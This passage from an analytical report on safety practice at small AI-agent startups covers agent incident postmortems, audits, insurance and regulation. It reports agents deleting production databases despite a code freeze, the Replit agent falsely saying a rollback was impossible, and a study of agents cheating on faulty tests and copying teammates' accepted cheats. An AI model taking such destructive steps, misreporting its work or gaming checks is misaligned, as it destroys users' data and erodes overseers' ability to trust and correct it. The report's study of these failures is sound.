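The interviews about negotiated lessons support his point about ambiguity. So does the PocketOS accident, after which the founder and the supplier published different accounts of the tokens and the backups.

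Companies worry most about their reputation when they write public incident reports. For *Failures and Fixes* (2020), Sillito and Kutomi skimmed 584 such reports to find 15 detailed enough to study. Most reports explained the cause and the fix, often to reassure users that the problem was over, but left out how the company had detected and investigated it. A small company needs those details to learn from other companies' incidents. The researchers also interviewed engineers about 15 other incidents and classed detection as late in 11 of them.

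Secrecy is less of an obstacle in software than it was in Sagan's nuclear commands, since companies publish hundreds of reports. But people may not read them. One of Sillito and Pope's interviewees couldn't tell which of his own company's reports were relevant to him, and thought perhaps one every two or three weeks was worth reading.

### Four accounts of agent accidents

In *How I Dropped Our Production Database*, Alexey Grigorev, who runs the course site DataTalks.Club and writes as alexeyondata, describes an incident on 26 February 2026. He was using the coding agent Claude Code to move a second website to Amazon's cloud service, AWS. He managed his servers with Terraform, a program that creates and deletes cloud infrastructure to match a written description. Terraform keeps a state file that lists what it has already built.

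1. The agent advised him to keep the two sites separate. He overruled it to save perhaps $5 to $10 a month.
2. He had changed computers and left the state file on the old one. With no record of the existing site, Terraform started building everything again.
3. He stopped it and told the agent to delete the duplicates.
4. While the agent worked, he copied the old state file across in an archive. The agent unpacked the archive and replaced the current state file with the old one, which he didn't notice.
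5. The agent then proposed `terraform destroy`, which deletes everything on the list. Since Terraform had created the duplicates, this seemed logical to him, and he let it run. But the list now described the live course site.

The command deleted the database and its automatic backups, including two and a half years of students' work. AWS support found a copy that Grigorev couldn't see in his account and restored it about 24 hours after the deletion. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* notes that he teaches Terraform in his courses, so more training probably wouldn't have helped.

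The Replit accident happened in July 2025, during a 12-day coding experiment by Jason Lemkin, founder of the software community SaaStr. Replit's agent deleted live data although Lemkin had declared a code freeze, a period in which nothing should change. Heise's *Artificial intelligence* reported that the project was a demonstration app containing real data, and that Replit then used one database for previews, tests and the live product. The agent wrongly told Lemkin that he couldn't roll the database back. Fortune reported that he recovered the data himself, while SFist (2025) reported that Replit confirmed the data was restored from backup.

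Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and announced the safeguards described earlier. According to NDTV, he also promised Lemkin a refund and a postmortem. The scores below are for Masad's immediate response, not the postmortem.

The table rates the Replit response, Grigorev's account and the two accounts of the PocketOS accident from 0 to 2. An account gets 2 for causes if it explains how several conditions combined, 2 for the author's own part if the author states plainly what their side did wrong, and 2 for repairs if the author's side has already made changes that work even when an agent makes the same mistake. The ratings are judgments, and another reader might move some by a point.

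| Account | Causes | Own part | Repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grigorev | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Railway | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Replit | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| PocketOS's founder | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Grigorev wrote "This incident was my fault", but he also changed his systems. Blaming oneself can end an inquiry as early as blaming somebody else, and his only repair would then have been to take more care. He put backups outside Terraform's control, moved the state file to shared storage and switched on deletion protection in two places. Every night, a program now restores the latest backup into a new database, runs a simple query to check that it works, and then stops the database so that he pays only for storage. This does the job of a monthly restore test with almost no work.

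Grigorev took away the agent's permission to run commands or write files, although Chandler (2026), in *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company's Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails*, says that none of his measures changed the agent. He now reviews every Terraform plan and runs every destructive command himself. This is his weakest safeguard, because he was also watching when he let the agent run the command that deleted the database. The new backups he describes are all at AWS, so a problem with his whole account could still affect them.

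In Railway's account, Abdelwahab admits faults in the delete command, which Railway had already fixed, and in the process for creating tokens, but doesn't explain why the customer waited so long for help. Sarah Bedell, a Railway marketer, told Chandler that much of the delay happened because a support engineer believed somebody was already working on the ticket. This is the diffusion of responsibility that Srinivasan and colleagues found in teams of agents, and any support team could learn from it. Much of the post is instead about Railway's products for agents, which suggests that it was partly meant to reassure customers.

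Crane explained clearly how the token, the delete command and the backups combined to cause the accident, though he was wrong about the tokens' limits. He mentioned storing the token only to say that Railway should have warned him. He blamed the accident on Cursor, Railway and "backup architecture", and all five changes he proposed were for suppliers to make. The Daily WTF, a site about programming disasters, pointed out PocketOS's own part in the accident. The company had left a powerful key in its code and relied on one supplier for both its database and its backups. The three-month-old copy also suggests that PocketOS had once kept backups elsewhere and stopped, and a postmortem would need to explain why.

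In fairness, Crane wrote roughly thirty hours after the deletion, during the emergency, and publicity may have helped him reach someone who could recover the data. ServiceNow's *Did you know Jer from PocketOS came to K26?* says he later shared his screen and walked an interviewer through the accident. A postmortem works better when it is written after the emergency, once its author no longer needs anything from the companies it criticises.

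### Why an agent's confession is weak evidence

Crane titled one section of his post "The agent's confession". Replit's agent produced something similar. According to Tom's Hardware, it said it had "panicked instead of thinking" and, when Lemkin asked for a score, rated the catastrophe 95 out of 100.

A person explaining a mistake can draw on imperfect memories of what they saw and intended. A model has little to draw on besides the conversation, which includes a question that already implies fault. As The Daily WTF points out, PocketOS's agent could list the rules it had broken because they were in the conversation, so the list doesn't show that the rules influenced its actions.

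A confession is only useful evidence if the model would be much less likely to produce it when the stated cause was false. Suppose a model apologises for guessing 90% of the time when a guess really caused the accident, and 80% of the time when the cause was something else, such as a misleading error message. If both causes seemed equally likely beforehand, the confession raises the probability of a guess only to

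0.9 / (0.9 + 0.8) = 53%.

These figures are invented, but the Replit agent gives a real reason for caution. The agent made a false, easily checked statement about rolling back the database, so its statement about panicking, which is much harder to check, deserves even less trust.

Blaming the agent has the same drawback as blaming an engineer. "The agent ignored its rules" is a bad-apple explanation. It suggests stricter rules or a different model as the fix, but doesn't explain why the agent had access to a token that could delete databases. Bedell's phrase "rogue customer AI" similarly leaves out Railway's part in the failure.

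Logs are better evidence than an agent's confession because they record what the agent received and did before anyone asked it to explain. Engineers can also run an agent again, which they can't do with a person. PocketOS could have rebuilt its staging system in a sandbox with a fake token and given the agent the same task 20 times. Suppose the agent deleted the volume in six of those runs, and in none of 20 more after the engineers rewrote the error message. If the new message made no difference, a result this favourable to it would occur only about 1% of the time. The confession is still worth reading because it can help engineers choose what to vary. The firm should run the test soon, before the supplier changes the model.

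### When the founder writes the report

Allspaw's method assumes that the engineer who made the mistake and the manager who might punish them are different people. At a small startup, the founder can be both, and can also write the postmortem. Founders have little reason to fear being fired, but they may fear a lawsuit or the loss of customers or investors. Crane, for instance, had already contacted lawyers. There may also be nobody to ask awkward questions about the postmortem, although Google says an unreviewed postmortem "might as well never have existed".

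A founder in this position needs an outside reader, such as an engineer at another startup who will trade reviews. Writing a private account before a public one also helps the founder avoid shaping the timeline to reassure customers. Any employee involved should describe what happened before the founder offers an explanation. The timeline should also cover the founder's own decisions, including those about money. Grigorev included his wish to save $5 to $10 a month, and that wish explains more about his accident than anything the agent wrote afterwards.

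Small firms also have too few incidents to show patterns. Suppose one underlying weakness causes a fifth of a firm's incidents. If the firm has four incidents a year, the chance that this weakness will cause two or more of them is only 18%. At Wikimedia, which averaged about 48 reports a year, two or more would be almost certain.

Averages are even less reliable. In the Verica Open Incident Database (VOID), a public collection of incident reports, most incidents are fairly short but a few last very long, so the average recovery time is a poor measure of how well a company responds. Suppose a startup has five outages in a year, lasting 20, 30, 40 and 50 minutes and 30 hours. The average is about six and a half hours. If the next year's five last 20, 30, 40, 50 and 60 minutes, the average falls to 40 minutes, but the median is 40 minutes in both years. The founder could easily credit a new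 procedure with an improvement that came from not having another 30-hour outage.

A firm with few incidents can learn more by studying each one closely, counting near misses and reading about other companies' accidents. Grigorev wrote in early March 2026 that he hadn't expected his backups to disappear along with his database. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) covered the story in Fortune on 18 March. PocketOS had the same weakness, and its deletion came about seven weeks after Grigorev published his account.

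Reading a postmortem isn't enough, as the unused wiki at the space center suggests. A firm of ten could spend an hour each month checking whether the events in one postmortem could happen to it. For Grigorev's, it would first check whether deleting its database also deletes the backups. PocketOS could have found its own answer in Railway's manual.

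## Whether careful habits survive success, growth and turnover

A startup can easily keep up a monthly one-hour review of other companies' accidents just after a scare. After a quiet year, the review looks like a waste of time, and half the staff may have joined too recently to know why the firm started it.

### How NASA came to accept damaged seals

The sociologist Diane Vaughan studied how people lose careful habits without deciding to. She coined "normalization of deviance" to describe how departures from a safety norm come to seem acceptable because nothing bad has followed. Her case was the O-rings on the space shuttle Challenger. In *System Effects, Failure, and Repair*, Vaughan (2024) retells the story from NASA's engineering records, which contradicted press reports that managers had knowingly broken safety rules to keep to the schedule.

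In 1981 the space shuttle's engineers found damage to its O-ring seals that they had not expected. They judged it acceptable and thought they had fixed the cause, and the next flight did no damage. Later flights did more damage. Each time, tests suggested that the second seal would hold if the first failed, so the engineers accepted a little more. Nobody had flown anything like the shuttle, and every part of it produced surprises, so each decision looked routine.

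The formal reviews didn't stop this. Before every launch, four levels of reviewers examined the judgment that the risk was acceptable, with 150 people at the last level. They fixed the problems they found, which added data supporting the original judgment and rarely delayed a launch. When the contractor's engineers objected to launching in the cold, some of their own charts contradicted the temperature limit they proposed, and NASA's rules required numerical evidence. Vaughan concludes that people followed the rules throughout. In 2003 NASA lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of treating strikes by loose foam as a maintenance problem.

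At an agent startup, the equivalent might be an agent that opens a file of passwords but does not use them. The first time this happens, two people discuss it over lunch, but by the tenth time the staff are used to seeing it in the log.

### The push towards the edge

The Danish safety researcher Jens Rasmussen tried to explain why work drifts in this direction in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He pictured people at work moving within a space with three edges. The firm goes broke beyond the first, the workload becomes more than people can bear beyond the second, and an accident happens beyond the third. Managers push people away from the first edge by asking for efficiency, and everybody moves away from the second by finding easier ways to do the job, so work drifts towards the third.

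People notice cost and effort every day, but they usually can't tell how close they are to an accident until one happens. Extra defences can make this harder to judge, because skipping one of several has no visible effect. For example, a firm that skips its monthly restore test saves three hours and sees no harm. Kroll and colleagues add that risk estimates tend to assume proper maintenance, which includes following procedures that seem unnecessary.

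Rasmussen's model is a diagram, not a measured law, and it doesn't predict how fast a firm will drift. Rasmussen's practical advice is to show people where safe operation ends and let them practise near that limit, which works better than telling them to be careful. The afternoon spent trying to destroy a test copy of the database shows people that limit and lets them practise near it.

*The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) applies Vaughan's idea to the largest AI developers. It names four mechanisms: pressure to ship, treating past success as proof of safety, structural secrecy, and the erosion of independent oversight. Structural secrecy is Vaughan's term for how divided work keeps warnings from the people who could act on them. Only the first two mechanisms apply easily to a firm of ten people. Most startups have no independent oversight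 to erode, and people in a firm that small hear each other's warnings well enough. Structural secrecy still occurs between companies, though, as when Railway didn't know what was in PocketOS's files.

Barkett and colleagues argue by analogy with Challenger, Three Mile Island and the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. They acknowledge that because all three cases ended in disaster, the cases can illustrate drift but can't show how often drift leads to disaster. They also concede that what they see at AI companies is consistent with drift but doesn't prove it. A company that loosens a safety policy may be drifting, or it may have learned that the rule was pointless.

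They do suggest a partial test, which is that a company's changes should follow new information about safety if it is learning, and competitive events if it is drifting. A startup could apply this test by recording the date and reason whenever it drops a check. A good reason would be that the agent no longer has a token that can delete anything. NASA's reason, that nothing had ever gone wrong, would be a bad one.

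### What a clean record is worth

Suppose an agent has completed 1,000 runs without an accident, and that each run has the same chance *p* of causing one, independently of the others. The chance of a clean record is then (1 − *p*)^1000. The largest *p* that the record hasn't ruled out, at the usual 95% level, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/1000) ≈ 0.003, or 3 in 1,000.

For any large number of clean runs *n*, the bound is about 3/*n*. At 200 runs a day, the firm built up its record in five days, and a rate of 3 in 1,000 would mean 0.6 accidents a day, or about one every two days. The true rate may be far lower, but the founder can't tell that from the record alone.

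Lowering the bound to one in a million would take three million accident-free runs, or 41 years at 200 a day. The count arguably starts again whenever the agent changes. If a supplier replaces the model every four months, the firm gets about 24,000 runs per model, and even a perfect record over those runs is consistent with a rate as high as one accident every 40 days. Barkett and colleagues similarly recommend gathering new evidence of safety for each generation of AI systems.

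A clean record does more harm when the firm acts on it. Imagine a firm that expects 0.1 serious accidents a quarter, or one every two and a half years. After each quiet quarter it drops a check, and each time the risk doubles. The chance that its first three quarters are all quiet is

e^−(0.1 + 0.2 + 0.4) = 0.50.

So about half of such firms would enter the fourth quarter with no accidents and eight times their original risk. Their staff would sincerely believe that the checks had been unnecessary. The numbers are invented, but the same thing happens whenever accidents are rare enough for a firm to loosen its habits several times between them.

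Near misses are the best warning sign because they are more common than accidents. If an agent tries to delete something it shouldn't 50 times for every time it succeeds, a rise in blocked attempts will show up long before an accident.

### More freedom for the agent

Some direct evidence suggests that people relax as they get used to an agent. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that new Claude Code users let it run without approving any actions in about 20% of sessions, while users who had reached 750 sessions did so in over 40%.

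In the same data, experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users, so this may not be drift, though it looks like it. Anthropic reads it as a change of method, from approving every step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, and the change is probably an improvement for harmless edits. But stepping in would not have helped PocketOS, whose database disappeared in nine seconds. People who reach 750 sessions within months are also unusual, and may have wanted more automation from the start. The study does not measure whether experienced users had more accidents.

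Standing permissions are more worrying than habits because they stay in force after the user's mood changes. By June 2026, according to Anthropic, nearly half of active command-line users had written a rule letting certain commands run without asking, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. Many of these rules covered general tools such as Python, which can do almost anything. A user who writes such a rule during tedious work has no reason to think of it again. A firm could make every rule expire each quarter unless somebody renews it.

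Attention can also fade within a day. In Anthropic's test of human review, people blocked about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

### Precedents that agents copy

Agents can pick up bad precedents from one another much faster than NASA's engineers did. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the test, which Vaid calls cheating, and the agent could report the problem instead.

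Agents working alone cheated 7% of the time. In teams that shared a record of earlier submissions, 94% of the agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. In networks of 256 agents where nothing was marked as accepted, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbor cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

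Warnings from an honest agent worked much better before the record marked a cheat as accepted. When the record contained one unlabeled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 did after one warning, and 2 did after two. Once the record had marked a cheat as accepted, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning. This resembles Vaughan's finding that the first acceptance, in 1981, was the critical one.

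The resemblance may be superficial, since an accepted cheat may simply show an agent a method that works, with nothing like a social norm involved. Most of the experiments used a single OpenAI model and a cheat that Vaid had planted, and all of them used programming tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, so the choice of model could matter more than anything else a startup does.

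Starting a new session for each task appears to be an easy way to reduce repeated cheating. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat cheated on 70% of new problems in the same conversation, compared with 32% for agents that had seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the rate fell to 39%, which removed most of the effect. However, a new session doesn't remove shortcuts already merged into the code, where every later agent can read them. Vaid recommends accepting work only after it passes tests that the agents can't see.

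### A firm with nothing to deviate from

Vaughan's idea requires an existing norm, which a new firm may not have. When Crane created his overly broad token, he wasn't departing from any PocketOS standard that anyone has described. Barkett and colleagues observe that where no mature standard exists, industry practice becomes the baseline. For a startup, that baseline is probably what the founders did in the first month and what their friends' companies do.

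The shuttle engineers also began with no rules for how the vehicle would behave, and wrote their standards one launch at a time. But they had expected no damage to the O-rings, so when they found some in 1981, they knew it was an anomaly. A startup that has never written down what its agent should and shouldn't touch can't tell when the agent has done something unexpected.

The remedy is for the founders to spend about an hour, before an agent goes live, writing down perhaps ten expectations, such as "it never opens a file outside the project folder" or "it never tries to delete more than five records". Anything in the logs that breaks one is an anomaly. The founders can still accept it, but two of them should have to agree and write down why, because they will rely on that decision when they consider the next anomaly. Some of the ten expectations will turn out to be wrong, and the firm learns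 by revising them.

### How long a founder's choices last

What founders do early also matters because it tends to last. The best evidence comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which studied young technology firms in Silicon Valley during the 1990s. The firms had at least ten employees, and nearly all were under about ten years old, when researchers first visited (Baron, Hannan and Burton, 2001, *Labor Pains*). The researchers asked each founder what kind of organization they had intended to build and sorted the answers into five employment models.

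| Model | Why people stay | Whom the firm hires | What keeps work in line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Interesting work | People with the skills it needs now | Colleagues |
| Star | Interesting work | People with long-term potential | Professional standards |
| Commitment | A sense of belonging | People who fit in | Colleagues |
| Bureaucracy | Interesting work | People with the skills it needs now | Formal procedures |
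| Autocracy | Money | People with the skills it needs now | The boss |

The founder's original model for the company predicted how much administration it had years later, while the current chief executive's model did not. The result is striking, but it relies on founders' memories of what they intended.

Among the 101 firms with usable figures, those that had changed their model had higher staff turnover, mostly because longer-serving employees left, and firms with higher turnover tended to have slower revenue growth. Some firms may have changed their model because people were already leaving. Baron and colleagues think this is unlikely but can't rule it out, because they couldn't date the changes exactly.

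Hannan, Baron and colleagues (2006), in *Organizational identities and the hazard of change*, then followed 154 of the firms until mid-2001, by which time 28 had failed. Changing the employment model roughly tripled the rate of failure. Bringing in an outside chief executive without changing the model made no appreciable difference. The result is more convincing because the researchers recorded the changes before the failures, but some hidden weakness could still have caused both the changes and the failures.

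None of the roughly 11 firms founded on the commitment model failed. At the sample's overall failure rate of 18%, 11 firms would all survive about 11% of the time by luck, so their survival is a weaker reason for a founder to copy the model than it seems.

None of these studies measured accidents, so their implications for safety are inferred. Most small software firms resemble the engineering model, in which colleagues supervise one another. As such a firm grows, somebody will want sign-offs and written procedures, which move it towards bureaucracy. Of the 49 engineering firms that Hannan and colleagues list, 12 had made this move. It was one of the more common changes, and Baron and colleagues found that common changes were generally less disruptive. So a growing firm can probably formalize without severe disruption. The risk is that the people who leave will be the ones who remember what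 the old tokens can do. A founder can reduce this risk by adopting the few formal rules that matter, such as requiring two people for any new production token, while the firm still has ten employees and nobody sees the rules as a change in its character.

### Outnumbered by newcomers

Turnover in the Stanford sample averaged 13% a year. Baron and colleagues calculate that at this rate, 57% of an original group remains after four years. If turnover doubled to 26%, just under 30% would remain.

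Growth dilutes the original group faster than departures do. If a firm of ten doubles in each of two years and loses 13% of its original staff a year, seven or eight of the ten would remain, about 19% of its 40 people. Even if none of them left, they would make up only 25%, and a habit the founders shared only in conversation would have to reach 30 newcomers.

Open conversation can survive growth better than this suggests. For *The Conversational Firm* (2016), sociologist Catherine Turco spent ten months inside a fast-growing marketing software company she calls TechCo. Its executives shared information widely and encouraged employees at every level to argue with them, and employees did. But the executives kept the power to decide, and some of the bureaucracy they had hoped to avoid proved necessary. An engineer at such a company would probably say that the agent's token was too broad, but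 might be unable to stop the release.

### Why new crews didn't sink the carriers

*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) describes how the aircraft carriers stayed reliable with young, changing crews. Crews spent months on exercises before each deployment, and most people aboard were learning one job while teaching another. Long-serving petty officers passed practical knowledge from one crew to the next. The researchers also saw advantages in the turnover, since people who moved between ships took good ideas with them, and having to explain a procedure to newcomers kept it from becoming an empty routine.

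The research on aircraft carriers included no carriers with stable crews for comparison, so it couldn't show that turnover helped. The Navy also trains people in its schools before sending them to a ship, and their jobs are much the same on every carrier. A startup's new engineer may know databases well but can't have learned about the firm's tokens anywhere else.

Vaughan's study of air traffic control is closer to that problem, because every control room handles different airspace and newcomers have to learn it there. In 2004 controllers from Manchester, New Hampshire, moved into a new building with the Boston controllers, whose airspace was busier and more complicated. People couldn't hear one another in the large room, and the first two Manchester controllers to train on Boston's airspace failed. A group of managers, union representatives and controllers from both sides then rearranged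 the room, divided the airspace so that nobody had to work beyond their skill, and matched pay to skill level. Senior controllers taught the others every day, while handling traffic and between shifts. The center became a model for later mergers.

Vaughan credits the controllers' long-established right to help shape such changes, which NASA's engineers lacked. That may well be part of the explanation, but airplanes are also a standard technology, whereas the shuttle was experimental. Agent startups also work with experimental technology, so training will probably do less for them than it did in Boston.

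Still, parts of this are easy to copy. In their first two weeks, a new engineer could restore a backup using only the written instructions and list every token that the agent's machine can read. If the instructions fail, the firm finds out before it needs them in an emergency. That engineer could then teach the next new hire. If each newcomer spends two days on this and the colleague who helps spends one, training ten people takes 240 hours, or just under 1% of the working time of a firm that grows from ten to 20 people over the year. This also spreads knowledge that might otherwise stay with one person, as it did at the space center.

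A startup also faces a kind of turnover that carriers didn't, because all its agents change at once when a supplier replaces its model. The closest equivalent to the Navy's exercises is to test the new model in a sandbox on a saved set of past near misses before giving it access to customers' data.

Newcomers are also best placed to notice drift, because they haven't yet learned what the firm considers normal. The three founders could ask their first employee in the second week to write down everything that looks odd about the payment agent, because most of it will look normal to the employee by the third month.

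## Outside pressure from customers, auditors, insurers and the law

A new employee stops noticing oddities after a few weeks, but an outsider who visits once a year never gets used to them. The organizations that high-reliability researchers studied had regulators and a public who noticed lapses quickly. Nobody inspects an agent startup in that way. A large customer can refuse to sign, an insurer can refuse to pay, and a supplier can cut the startup off, but most of these outsiders judge the startup by documents it wrote about itself.

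### What large customers ask

Before a large company buys software, its security staff usually send the seller a questionnaire. The fourth version of one widely used form, the Cloud Security Alliance's CAIQ, had 261 yes-or-no questions on topics such as encryption, backups and access to live systems. The seller fills in the form, attaches any certificates it has, and negotiates over the answers the buyer dislikes. The contract may require the seller to report security breaches within a set time.

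Customers probably put the strongest outside pressure on most agent startups, because sales depend on satisfying them. W1REsys rebuilt its message server partly because larger customers were coming. Those customers would have noticed lost messages, but a buyer can't see whether anyone tests the backups. If asked whether it had a restore procedure, the firm with the policy binder could truthfully say yes, although nobody had followed the procedure since the spring. The buyer would learn more by asking for the date and result of the last restore.

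A firm that answers 20 questionnaires a year at four hours each spends 80 hours on them, more than twice the time monthly restores would take. A startup whose customers are small, like PocketOS's car rental companies, may never receive a questionnaire.

### What a SOC 2 audit tests

Many startups answer part of the questionnaire with a SOC 2 report, in which an independent accounting firm gives an opinion on a company's controls. The company describes its system and lists the controls it relies on. For a Type I report, the auditor judges whether the controls are suitably designed as of a given date. For a Type II report, the auditor also examines samples of records to test whether the controls worked over a period, often three to twelve months.

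The criteria, set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants, cover security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy, but only security is compulsory. The security criteria include least privilege, the principle that an account should have only the permissions its job requires, so an audit could catch a token like PocketOS's. If one of a firm's 40 tokens is too broad, an auditor who examines ten at random has a 25% chance of finding it. A token that nobody remembers creating won't be on the auditor's list. The criterion on testing recovery plans is part of availability, which a startup can leave out. None of the criteria deals specifically with what an agent might do with its permissions.

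An audit's conclusions about an AI system can also become misleading within days or weeks, according to *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* proposes that findings lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them stop holding, and that major releases or serious incidents trigger new reviews. These proposals are for the largest AI developers, but a startup that changes its agent five times a day has the same problem with a yearly report.

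### Certificates without tests

Michael Power, a British accounting scholar, made a broader objection in *The Audit Society* (1997). He argued that auditors increasingly check an organization's systems of control instead of the work itself, so organizations learn to produce records that auditors can check. These records reassure outsiders, though the work itself may change little.

The best-documented recent accusation concerns Delve, a startup that sold software for preparing SOC 2 and similar certifications. Delve was supposed to collect evidence for independent auditors to judge. In March 2026, the anonymous writer DeepDelver (2026) accused the company in *Delve* of fabricating evidence and writing conclusions that audit firms simply approved. According to Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*, the accusation drew on a leaked spreadsheet of links to draft reports, including 494 SOC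 2 reports. Customers had paid as little as $6,000 to $15,000 for packages of certifications.

Delve's chief executive, Karun Kaushik, called the allegations "falsified" and "AI-generated", according to Infinity Compliance. Inc. reported that the company also said its reports resembled one another because they followed standard industry templates. Templates could explain identical descriptions of controls, but not test results written before anyone had done a test, if that is what the drafts contain. Delve has since left Y Combinator, the startup investor that backed it, but that doesn't prove the allegations. The accusation that certificates were issued without testing is detailed, but it remains disputed and unproven.

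Inc. named AI startups among Delve's customers, though one of those named, Lovable, denied being a customer. A startup that bought such a report in good faith could still suffer. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) points out that liability may fall on the companies that relied on the certificates. Others blame the SOC 2 system as well as Delve. Oliver's *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* argues that SOC 2 had already become a "checkbox exercise", though Oliver hadn't verified the allegations. Chio's *SOC 2 Is Broken. The Delve Scandal Is Showing Us How* (2026) similarly criticizes the gap between a report and a vendor's actual practice, though Chio runs a company that sells tools for checking vendors.

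Power's objection applies even if every auditor is honest, but a founder can partly get around it. The company lists its own controls, so it can include a monthly restore and a quarterly review of tokens. An auditor who samples the records would notice if the company had skipped four restores during a busy spring. This helps prevent the slow loss of habits, because the company has a reason to do the restores even in a quiet year.

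### What agent developers disclose

Customers who don't want to rely on certificates could look for published test results, but *The 2025 AI Agent Index* shows that they would find little. It covers eight kinds of safety information for each of 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025, and 135 of the 240 entries had no public information. That share was 66% for agents sold to businesses, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents.

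| Information the researchers could not find | Agents, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| Any compliance standard, such as SOC 2 | 5 |
| Any technical guardrails | 9 |
| A safety framework | 10 |
| Third-party testing | 23 |
| Results of internal safety tests | 25 |

Developers were much more likely to advertise a certificate than to publish a test result. HubSpot, for example, listed SOC 2 among the certifications for its Breeze agents and named the firm that had tried to break into them, but didn't publish that firm's methods or results. Buyers' questionnaires could explain this pattern, but so could the fact that certificates are easier to publish and less likely to embarrass anyone.

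Developers may have run safety tests that the researchers didn't find, because the researchers used only public information and developers' replies. Developers had four weeks to correct the entries, but those of only four of the 30 agents replied with anything substantial. Any embarrassment at being publicly listed as having no safety results was not enough to get a substantial reply from the others.

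The Index doesn't separate small firms from large ones. An agent could qualify through its developer's $1 billion valuation or prominence in the industry, or through heavy public interest, so the Index leaves out most ten-person firms. One young startup in the sample, Browser Use, gave users no way to step in while its agent was working, but neither did Perplexity's browser, which had much more funding behind it. The previous edition, *The AI Agent Index* (Casper, Bailey and colleagues, 2025), used broader criteria and also found plenty of information on what agents could do but little on safety. Small startups probably disclose even less, since they have nobody to write the documents, but neither edition shows this.

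### Insurers

An insurer has a better reason than an auditor to care what a startup does, because it pays when something goes wrong. For an agent startup, the most important cover is usually errors and omissions insurance, which pays customers' claims that a product or service failed them. Cyber insurance often covers a firm's own losses from a security breach, but it may not cover the damage when an agent uses a valid token to delete a database, because nobody broke in.

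Insurers can change a firm's habits through a policy's price, conditions or exclusions. Price is the weakest of these for a small firm. Suppose a policy costs $10,000 a year and the insurer takes 15% off for firms that test their backups every month. The discount saves $1,500, but the tests take 36 hours a year, which costs $2,160 at $60 an hour. The firm would have a much stronger reason to run the tests if the insurer refused to cover it without them, particularly if a large customer required the insurance.

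Insurers' security conditions work only if applicants answer honestly, and insurers often check the answers only after a loss. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel the cyber policy of International Control Services, an American electronics manufacturer, because the company had misstated where it used multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login). The two sides then agreed to cancel the policy. A founder who falsely claims to have tested backups may therefore be paying for insurance that won't cover a loss.

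Some insurers would rather not cover AI at all. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. W. R. Berkley has drafted a broader exclusion that can also apply to errors and omissions policies. When a policy excludes AI, the startup bears the risk itself and the insurer no longer has a reason to ask about it. Brundage and colleagues urge governments to approve or reject insurers' requests for exclusions quickly.

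The AI Underwriting Company links insurance for agents to audits against its own standard, which include tests of the agent itself. These audits are closer to what a buyer needs than a SOC 2 report. But the company also profits from selling the standard, so its claims records will matter more than its certificates. It has few claims records so far because the business is new.

### Model suppliers' usage rules

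Nearly all the agents in the Index run on models from the GPT, Claude or Gemini families, so three companies could impose rules on almost every agent startup. They can suspend customers who break their terms, and most agent startups' products would stop working if that happened.

These rules mainly concern what a startup uses a model for. OpenAI's October 2025 usage policy prohibited automating high-stakes decisions in areas such as medicine, credit and employment without human review. Anthropic's September 2025 policy required human review and disclosure for some sensitive uses, such as legal and financial advice, when the output went to consumers, but exempted dealings between businesses. It would probably have allowed the three founders' payment agent, which they sell to other companies, to run without human review.

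PocketOS wasn't doing anything that such a policy forbids, since repairing a staging system is an ordinary use of a coding agent. A supplier can see the text going into and out of its model, but it generally can't tell what a startup's access tokens allow or whether a backup exists. The Index describes the same difficulty with platforms on which customers build their own agents, where the platform can't anticipate every use and the customer can't inspect the model. Usage rules therefore do more to keep startups out of certain businesses than to make them careful in the permitted ones.

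### What the law requires

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to "frontier developers", companies that have trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A startup that only rents such a model is not a frontier developer. The heaviest duties, such as publishing a framework for managing catastrophic risks, apply only to frontier developers that, together with their affiliates, have annual revenue above $500 million. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic report with each new model, report critical safety incidents and protect whistleblowers. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* describes a federal draft that includes similar reports on matters such as a model's intended uses and restrictions.

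SB 53 also defines a catastrophe as a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, which is far more harm than the accidents at PocketOS or Replit caused. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, would have required outside audits of the safeguards on the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). SB 53 does not require such audits.

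The European Union's AI Act also covers small firms, because most of its duties depend on what a system is for. A firm of ten that sells an agent for screening job applicants in the EU has a high-risk product and must manage its risks, keep logs and design it so that people can oversee it. An agent that matches invoices isn't on the high-risk list. The high-risk duties were due to start in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to delay them, in some cases until August 2028, so a founder needs to check the current timetable. A startup of any size must also make sure that people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious.

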